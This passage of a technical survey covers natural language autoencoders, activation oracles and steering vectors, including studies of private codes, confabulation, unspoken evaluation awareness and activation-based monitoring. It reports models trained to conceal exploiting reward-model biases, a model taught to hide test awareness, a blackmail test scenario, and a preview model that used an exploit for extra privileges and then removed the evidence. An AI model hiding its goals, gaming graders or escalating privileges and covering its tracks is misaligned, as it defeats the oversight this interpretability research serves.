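The vector h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a system that always guesses the average. This error is also called the spread. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

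If h and R(z) both have length 1, their squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Suppose this error averages 0.18 and the spread is 0.60. Then the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.60 = 0.70, and the average cosine is 1 − 0.18/2 = 0.91. The cosine looks better because activations already tend to point in similar directions. For unit vectors, the spread is 1 − ‖h̄‖², so the average activation h̄ in this example has length √0.40. Always guessing the direction of h̄, without using the description, would therefore give an average cosine of about 0.63.

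Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the FVE of NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. With the spread from the example, cosine would rise from about 0.8 to about 0.9. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

Other runs ended at similar values. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports 0.752 for the released verbalizer of a 7-billion-parameter model, measured on the data used in training. An outside reproduction on a newer model, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, started reinforcement learning at 53% and levelled off at around 78% after 800 steps.

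A higher FVE does not mean a more useful NLA when the models differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their three NLAs through five tests where the correct content of the activations was known. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but scored best on four of the five. Opus may represent the relevant facts more clearly, or its activations may contain more other content that is hard to put into words. Within each training run, scores on all five tests rose along with the FVE, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

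### Cost and reuse

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 graphics processors each, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training for just one layer of the model thus took 576 GPU-hours, excluding the warm start. This is more than six times what Karvonen and colleagues needed to train an activation oracle on a much larger model. Reading is also slow, since each activation takes several hundred tokens.

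An NLA trained for one model can also read lightly fine-tuned versions of it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the released NLAs for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer could read a vector that no text had produced. They combined the activations of related words, as in king − man + woman, although the verbalizer had been trained only on single activations. With activations taken at the words themselves, it named the expected fourth word in 80–87% of its descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. It might have simply associated the answer with one of the added words, so they looked at the cases in which the third word's activation alone never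 led the verbalizer to mention the answer. The combined vector still did so in 77–82% of descriptions. The verbalizer had evidently learned something about how directions combine, as well as what typical activations look like.

### Private codes and copied text

Two cooperating models can score well in ways that don't help a human reader. They might develop steganography, a private code in which the text conveys information that its ordinary meaning does not. Or the verbalizer might copy out the original text, and the reconstructor could then recompute the activation from it.

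To look for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions in ways that keep their meaning, then passed them to the same reconstructor. Reordering the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, and the loss did not grow during training. If the reconstructor had relied on a code in particular words or their order, these changes would have lowered the FVE much more. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the description to two or three sentences did lower it substantially, but both of these rewrites remove information as well as changing the wording, so the drop is hard to interpret.

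These tests cannot rule out a code at the level of meaning. "Marching band" translated into French is still a marching band, and a reconstructor that had learned to connect marching bands with recipes could probably still use it. Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Let σ be any consistent relabelling that turns each text into a different one and can be undone. Have the verbalizer write σ(z) instead of z, and have the reconstructor undo the relabelling first:

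R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

The reconstructions and all scores based on them stay the same, but a person who reads the new text literally finds different claims in it.

A better check uses a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer and so couldn't have learned its code. Denamganaï took reconstructors from other NLAs and had them match descriptions to short accounts of the conversations the activations came from. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the verbalizer's own partner. For Gemma-3-12B, the partner did better when the accounts kept their original wording, which suggests that this pair had developed some private conventions. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, even the Qwen verbalizer's partner closed just 18% of the distance to a perfect ranking, so a small private code could be hard to notice at that level of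 performance.

In the original set-up, the verbalizer cannot reproduce many of the training texts in full, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and those texts are longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it still sometimes quotes sentences from the text word for word.

Quoting even a short piece of the original text can greatly improve reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a variant on Qwen3-8B whose verbalizer receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, without any description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant. An FVE in the range reported for the Claude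 models can therefore come from knowing the last few words. By the end of training, the variant did no worse than the standard NLA on their other tests, so they do not regard the copying as a serious problem yet.

### Changing what goes in and what earns a reward

Bazzani and Mossing tested four changes to the method on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Their baseline reads one token's activation at layer 24 and is trained with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

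Layers other than 24 may also hold relevant information. The baseline was trained only on layer 24, but it found some secret words in models trained for the Taboo test more reliably when given an early-layer activation. The first change therefore gave the verbalizer 28 vectors for the same token, one from each layer from 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. The new NLA was better than the baseline at naming those secret words and at naming concepts that the experimenters had added at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

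Next, they added information from earlier in the text. A small attention layer takes the layer-24 activations hₛ of all earlier tokens and combines them into one extra vector:

pₜ = Σₛ wₛ W_V hₛ, with wₛ proportional to exp(τ·cos(hₜ, W_K hₛ))

Training also sets the matrices W_K and W_V and the number τ. The extra vector clearly made it easier to infer from descriptions of a prose excerpt which of three historical periods the excerpt was written in. The other results stayed about the same.

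The third change was meant to reduce false claims. After the normal 500 rounds, training continued for another 50 with a bonus for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original text and some possible continuations, then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score, wrong ones lowered it, and claims it could not check had no effect. The bonus added to the reconstruction reward was β(s − 5)/4. This β is separate from the one in the penalty and was chosen so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially, but the NLA became somewhat worse at naming injected concepts.

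The bonus has to be applied late in training. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mostly by being vaguer. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which is correct but much less specific. With the bonus applied only in the last 50 rounds, a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

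Bazzani and Mossing combined these three changes into one recipe, which beat the baseline on most of their tests. It did not help with guessing the age of a blog's author or telling whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer.

The fourth change, which they kept separate, reduces the computation needed to read long texts. The verbalizer receives the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, each first scaled to length 1, and the reconstructor rebuilds the average for layer 24. In three quarters of the training examples, the window contains just one token, so the NLA can still read single activations. Whether averaging helps depends on the content. In the Taboo models, the secret word was easiest to read at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows diluted it. When the model had invented a record because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout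 the false passage, so wider windows made them easier to detect until the window extended beyond the passage. Training on averages made the NLA better at reading secret words and injected concepts in wide windows.

### More training is not always better

All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. After that the tests diverged, averaged over four recipes with three runs each:

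| Test | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Naming the secret word | Keeps improving for most of training |
| Naming an injected concept | Keeps improving for most of training |
| Effect of a misleading hint | No further gain |
| Age of a blog's author | No further gain |
| Method used to solve a mathematics problem | Declines |
| Historical period of a text | Declines |

The reconstruction reward kept improving throughout. In the mathematics test, the model had to answer immediately, so any working took place inside it. A judge checked the descriptions for a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". Mentioning the method may help a human auditor a great deal but do little to rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that, because space in the description is limited, training gradually replaces such content with details that help more in rebuilding the activation.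 They did not test this directly.

Some results may also have stayed flat because the activations hold little information about an author's age or about what the model would have answered without the hint. If so, no amount of training can teach the verbalizer to report it. By contrast, the scores that kept rising suggest that the reward already favours the relevant information and that the verbalizer needs more practice at reporting it.

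Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores on their own five tests improved throughout training, but the quality of the writing fell steadily and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Anyone training an NLA therefore can't decide when to stop from the FVE alone, and needs separate tests for the kinds of information they hope to read.

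## How far the translated text can be trusted

A reading can be wrong about the model's input or about what the model is doing with it. It can also be right about both and still add nothing we couldn't learn from the input alone. Most measurements of confabulation concern claims about the input, because anyone can check those against the original text.

### Claims about the input

In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described activations from ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and checked them against the document, though it sometimes made mistakes. Claims about a document's theme were correct more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records cited the *Joseon Wangjo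 Sillok*, a source that the passage never mentioned.

A claim in the translated text is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of nearby tokens. The experimenters translated the activation at each of the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether claims in the final translation also appeared in the earlier ones. Neighbouring activations are similar, though, so an error could recur too.

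The reconstructor provides another check. If a claim describes something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

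False claims are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model check descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it, and these claims took up more than half of the descriptions. The measure is strict, because a correct statement about what the model expects next could count as unsupported. One source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text ended with someone's real name, but gave that name as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. The descriptions were still informative enough that another model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates in 97–99% of cases.

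It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude NLAs, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects was between 0.78 and 0.96. Both quantities change during training, so the correlation does not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

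A description that gets the theme right is enough to recognise a text but not to settle a disputed detail. In Denamganaï's matching tests, models had to distinguish a true account of a conversation from false versions with one or two claims changed. A score of 0 means they did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. A language model given the NLA descriptions scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, compared with 92–100% when given the transcript. An activation oracle's answers gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. When the task was only to match accounts to the right conversation, methods based on the Qwen NLA scored 58–74%.

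Confabulation is harder to spot in an oracle's answers, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers into oracles. When they asked one about a poor answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewording of a question also changed the oracles' test scores by up to 10%.

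### Claims about the model's processing

We have no transcript of a model's processing to compare a reading with, but some readings have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In all five transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the readings referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

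In another case, someone rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence an output, supported this account. The readings mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

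### Unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in real use. Developers usually check what a model writes for signs of *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

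Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in NLA readings for unspoken awareness of being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that the engineer is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA reading included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the readings changed when they should. For each transcript, the NLA described the activations of 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses. The researchers counted the model as aware of being tested if a grader found a reference to a test in any of these descriptions. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

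Only 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday use of the coding tool Claude Code counted as showing evaluation awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Adding a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations the experimenters tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

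These rates depend heavily on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would make about 5% of transcripts count as aware, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The readings can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being in a test more often than the readings indicated awareness. The 50 tokens rarely fell within the short passage where the model wrote about it, but even readings of tokens next to that passage showed no awareness.

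Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way to all three changes. The experiments show that the readings pick up a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to label each prompt by training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents described a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The researchers then trained the model further so that it would not mention the subject in its written reasoning. When the system prompt said the model belonged to this family, it wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and in 14.8% of conversations from real users. When the system prompt also said the interaction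 was an evaluation, the model wrote the symbol in 62.1% of the real-user conversations.

They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear classifiers, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, but none did so reliably. They did not test NLAs, and they built all the readers on the original model, before it had learned the habit. The symbol also hardly ever appeared in staged scenarios where the model acts as an agent. The failure may therefore not extend to the kind of awareness in the blackmail test, but it is a reason for caution about using oracles to detect awareness that a model does not express.

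### A planted secret

An audit is easier to score when the people who set it up know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

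Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, the agent provoked an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and found readings that connected the habit to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a fixed vocabulary of learned features, did not reliably help.

NLAs helped agents find the common cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. An NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, because those often found the fictional documents almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way up the model mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

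The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its own weights held some knowledge of the fictional documents. It may itself have supplied part of the connection between chocolate and reward models. The auditor's conclusion would be correct either way, but the result does not show that the activation contained the connection.

### Unspoken steps in mathematics

A model that answers a mathematics problem immediately must do any working internally. Researchers gave competition problems to three open models, asked for immediate answers, and used the released NLAs to describe the hidden state at the last token before each answer. Gemma-3-27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For those 45, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at a calculation that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a coherent chain of reasoning. For wrong answers, the figures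 were 14% and about 1%. Results were similar for Llama-3.3-70B and much worse for Qwen2.5-7B.

The model may have guessed on many of the problems it got wrong. But the verbalizer may also have inferred the problem and the answer from the activation and then made up a suitable method, which is easier when the answer is correct. The researchers could not rule this out. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone, the best of ten reconstructed the activation as well as the real description did.

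The reconstructions were also too imprecise to follow details of a calculation. In one test, the researchers varied a single number in a problem about the price of soup. For all three models, the average activation over these variants was a better estimate of each variant's activation than the NLA's reconstruction. An NLA can therefore have a high FVE on varied text and still fail to distinguish two versions of the same problem.

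An activation oracle for another Qwen model produced clearer evidence of invented reasoning. Given activations from the whole problem, it reliably wrote plausible solutions that reached the right answer, and it did so just as often when the model under study had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had apparently reconstructed the problem and solved it itself.

### What a reading adds to the text

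This is an example of text inversion, which makes high benchmark scores hard to interpret. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a control in which the reader model receives the input text of the model under study instead of its activations. The reader should then do worse on questions that require *privileged information*, meaning information available only inside the model under study. On some existing benchmarks, the reader did no better with the activations than with the text, so those benchmarks cannot show that a method reads anything beyond the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their five tests of NLAs, since a language model given the full text would probably also score well on them.

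Denamganaï proves a related limit. Let Y be a fact that the transcript x settles, h an activation and z its description. Then

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No description can therefore help with such a fact more than the transcript would help an ideal reader.

A description can still make information easier to use, because no real reader is ideal. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a prose excerpt, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations chosen at random from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Knowing these attributes could help a model predict the next word, but Qwen3-8B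 probably never learned to report them during its training as an assistant.

The comparison does not show how much the activations contributed, because the verbalizer has had training that Qwen3-8B lacks. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the verbalizer's descriptions. That option is unavailable when the model under study is the strongest available.

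Readings could add most where the transcript does not settle a question, such as what caused an answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to test what caused a model's answers. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had evidently misled it.

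An AI agent collected thousands of such experiments. A second model received the original transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. The second model could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

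None of these tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. This was true with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, even after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The predictors did use the tools' output, which sometimes revealed something relevant, such as a memorised association, but misled them about as often. The output usually mentioned both the concept the edit targeted and the resulting behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

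One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what would have happened with a different prompt. This may also explain why longer training did not help on Bazzani and Mossing's hint test. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed its mark to see whether the answer changed.

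In Denamganaï's version of the hint test, which used two other models, a linear classifier could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. But the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them could recover little of this information. The logit lens and the oracle also fell short of the classifier. At least for these two models, then, a description can omit information that a simple classifier can detect in the activation.

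### Why training permits false claims

As Šekrst and Geld objected, an NLA's training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. False details can help with this. For instance, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor identify the topic as Korean history. Private codes cannot fully explain the poor separation of true accounts from false ones, because the Qwen NLA also did badly at this and showed no sign of a private code.

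Lek and colleagues describe another weakness of the objective. Many activations are compatible with the same description z. If all vectors have length 1, the best reconstruction points in the direction of the compatible activations' mean, μ(z), and its expected squared error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The mean is zero, so the expected error is 2. A description that correctly narrows the options to east or west leaves the mean at zero and the error at 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

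Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is enough to identify the original as east, so the verbalizer now earns a reward for the same description. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness, slowed the growth of unsupported claims and produced fewer writing defects. It still doesn't reward claims for being true, so useful false details can survive.

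Other researchers reward accuracy directly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the reader reconstructs a short text from one activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. The reader then learns to prefer reconstructions with a higher reward:

R = λ_g G + λ_d D + λ_a A

Here G and D are the scores for answers to questions about the gist and the details, A measures how well names and numbers match those in the source, and the three weights sum to 1. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the average question score from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. On clinical summaries, the reader invented patients' names far less often than readers trained to answer questions directly.

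The training had the side effect of making outputs more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%, and from 0.3% to 56% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The reward also concerns only the source text, so a reader trained this way may describe the input more accurately without getting better at describing what the model does with it. The accuracy bonus that Bazzani and Mossing added late in training has the same limit, since claims that the judge cannot check do not affect it.

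### What a reader fails to mention

Training can also teach a reader to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, and then trained oracles on these copies' activations. Oracles named the secret word of the model they were trained on in 35% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

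Linear classifiers could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. These figures are for models trained only on the secret-keeping task, which still gave hints. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse. Training on an altered model does not always create a blind spot, since the NLA in the hidden-objective audit began as a copy of such a model and still revealed that model's secret.

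Omissions matter when people use readings for oversight. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator could treat a reading that describes nothing incriminating as proof of innocence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can find it in the activations.

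### Use in monitoring

Developers already use readings in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that, in NLA readings from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the model sometimes seemed to take a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. They also report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA readings described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Because readings are slow to produce, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to read.

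In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring models by inspecting their activations directly. Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation-based monitoring. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was internally representing when it acted.

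## Turning a sentence into a direction in activation space

The simplest writer needs no training. Run the model on a text with some property and on a similar text without it, record the activation at the same layer in both runs, and subtract one from the other. The difference serves as a steering vector. In a later run, on any prompt, software adds it to the residual stream:

h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here v is the difference rescaled to length 1 and α is the injection strength, so the added vector is α times as long as the activation h.

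### What the addition does to an activation

If v is perpendicular to h, the activation turns by an angle of arctan α and its new length is ‖h‖√(1 + α²), by Pythagoras. At α = 0.25 it turns by 14 degrees and grows by 3%. At α = 1 it turns by 45 degrees and grows by 41%. If the angle between v and h is less than 90 degrees, the same push turns the activation less and lengthens it more. If the angle is greater than 90 degrees, the push cancels part of h.

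The change in direction usually matters more than the increase in length, because attention and the MLP in each later layer read a rescaled copy of the stream. After rescaling, the original h contributes 1/√(1 + α²) of its former length. That is 97% at α = 0.25 but only 71% at α = 1, so a strong injection weakens the contribution of what the model had already computed. The increase in length also has an effect, because later layers add outputs of roughly their usual size to a longer vector and so change its direction less.

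### Activation addition

Earlier researchers had used gradient descent to find each steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed the vector by subtraction instead and called the method *activation addition*. It needs only one pair of short prompts. The software pads them to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's token by token, multiplies the result by a coefficient c, and adds it to the activations at chosen positions in the user's prompt. Because c multiplies the raw difference d, the injection strength in the formula above is α = c‖d‖/‖h‖, which varies from token to token.

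They first tried it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. When they added the difference between "Love" and "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner and colleagues ran a more systematic test with a vector for weddings, adding it at different layers and counting how many completions contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without the vector. The effect was present at the first layer, peaked around layer 6 and then declined.

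A model that repeated "wedding" endlessly would pass a test that requires only one word, so they also measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text, on sentences from 300,000 web documents. The vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on unrelated ones, so it had shifted the model's predictions towards weddings without making them worse in general. Vectors for a range of other topics were less effective, making on-topic completions only 5–20% more frequent, and the vector for "art" did not work.

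### Averaging over many pairs

Two prompts always differ in more than one respect. "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and likely continuations as well as in meaning, and the difference between their activations includes all of this. Averaging the differences over many pairs helps because the component that all pairs share stays the same, while unrelated differences partly cancel, shrinking roughly as 1/√n for n independent pairs.

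*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) builds a vector for joy in this way, by averaging the activations of joyful texts and subtracting the average for texts in other styles. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) averages activations over every token of the responses with and without a trait, such as childlike language. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the pairwise differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages.

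*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists two other common methods, which can give a different direction. One takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. The other trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights as the direction.

Averaging cannot remove a difference that appears in every pair. If the joyful examples are also shorter than the others, the vector will encode brevity as well as joy. Each new property also requires a new set of examples, which is impractical if people can type arbitrary requests.

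### HyperSteer

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a single network to produce a vector for any written instruction. A network whose output serves as a setting for another network is called a *hypernetwork*. Theirs is a copy of the model it steers, with some of the later layers removed. It works as follows:

1. The model under control processes the user's prompt, for example a request to explain how to sort a list of numbers, and the software records its activations at layer 20.
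2. The hypernetwork reads the steering instruction, for example "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". In every layer, extra attention heads let it consult the recorded activations.
3. A small MLP converts the hypernetwork's final state at the last token of the instruction into one vector.
4. The software adds this vector to the model's residual stream at layer 20, at every token position.

Training uses about 16,000 instructions, with roughly 72 user prompts for each. Every example includes a response that follows both the prompt and the instruction. The steered model predicts that response, and the error passes back through the model to the hypernetwork, whose weights are the only ones that change. Because the error is measured on the response, training doesn't require a correct vector for each instruction.

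The data come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In its tests, a judge model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on following the user's prompt, following the steering instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

On 500 instructions that were not in its training set, HyperSteer scored 0.608 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.934 with a 9-billion-parameter one. Putting the instruction into the prompt scored higher, at 0.762 and 1.091. HyperSteer is on par with prompting, as Sun and colleagues describe it, only for instructions from its training set. On the smaller model, its vectors for unseen instructions still beat those of ReFT-r1, which scored 0.509. ReFT-r1 trains a separate vector for each instruction and was the best earlier steering method in the benchmark.

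Access to the user's prompt was important. On unseen instructions with the smaller model, a version given only the instruction scored 0.373, and a version given the prompt as text but not the activations scored 0.480. The best direction for an instruction evidently depends on what the model is processing at the time, which a fixed vector cannot reflect. Each doubling of the number of training instructions also raised the score by about the same amount.

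The input can be a user's values instead of a sentence. *VISTA* (2026) uses a much smaller hypernetwork, with 2.4 million parameters, to convert values inferred from a few survey answers into a steering vector for predicting the user's other answers. For free-form writing, its hypernetwork produces 16 vectors that go in front of the prompt.

### Following a path instead of making one jump

Even HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, argue that this restriction, and the restriction to a single step, hold steering back. Their method, FLAS, learns a *velocity field*, a function v(h, t, c) that takes an activation h, a time t and a written concept c, and returns the direction in which the activation should move next. Software then moves the activation in N small steps over a total time T:

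hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The direction can change at every step because v takes the activation's new position as input. T sets the strength. If v always returned the same vector for a given concept, the steps would add up to T times that vector, which is ordinary steering.

A single transformer block computes the velocity. It attends to the concept, which the model's first two layers encode, and to the activations of earlier tokens, so each token gets its own path. Jin and colleagues trained the block on the AxBench data, again by having the steered model predict the desired response. During training, they varied T between 0.5 and 2 so that users could choose the strength later, and penalised the block for giving different concepts similar directions. The standard version takes three steps.

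| Method | 2B model, seen | 2B model, unseen | 9B model, seen | 9B model, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

"Seen" means the concept was in the training data, though the user prompts were always new. The simplest writer, averaged differences, scores low when requests are specific and the answer must also stay fluent and useful.

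FLAS clearly beats prompting on the smaller model. On the larger one, its lead on unseen concepts is only 0.022, and the two methods were tested on different concepts because the benchmark's list of unseen concepts is not public. Jin and colleagues drew their own sample of 100 and took the scores for prompting and HyperSteer from earlier papers. The 95% confidence interval on the FLAS score for the smaller model is about ±0.05. If the uncertainty is similar for the larger model, FLAS and prompting perform about equally well there.

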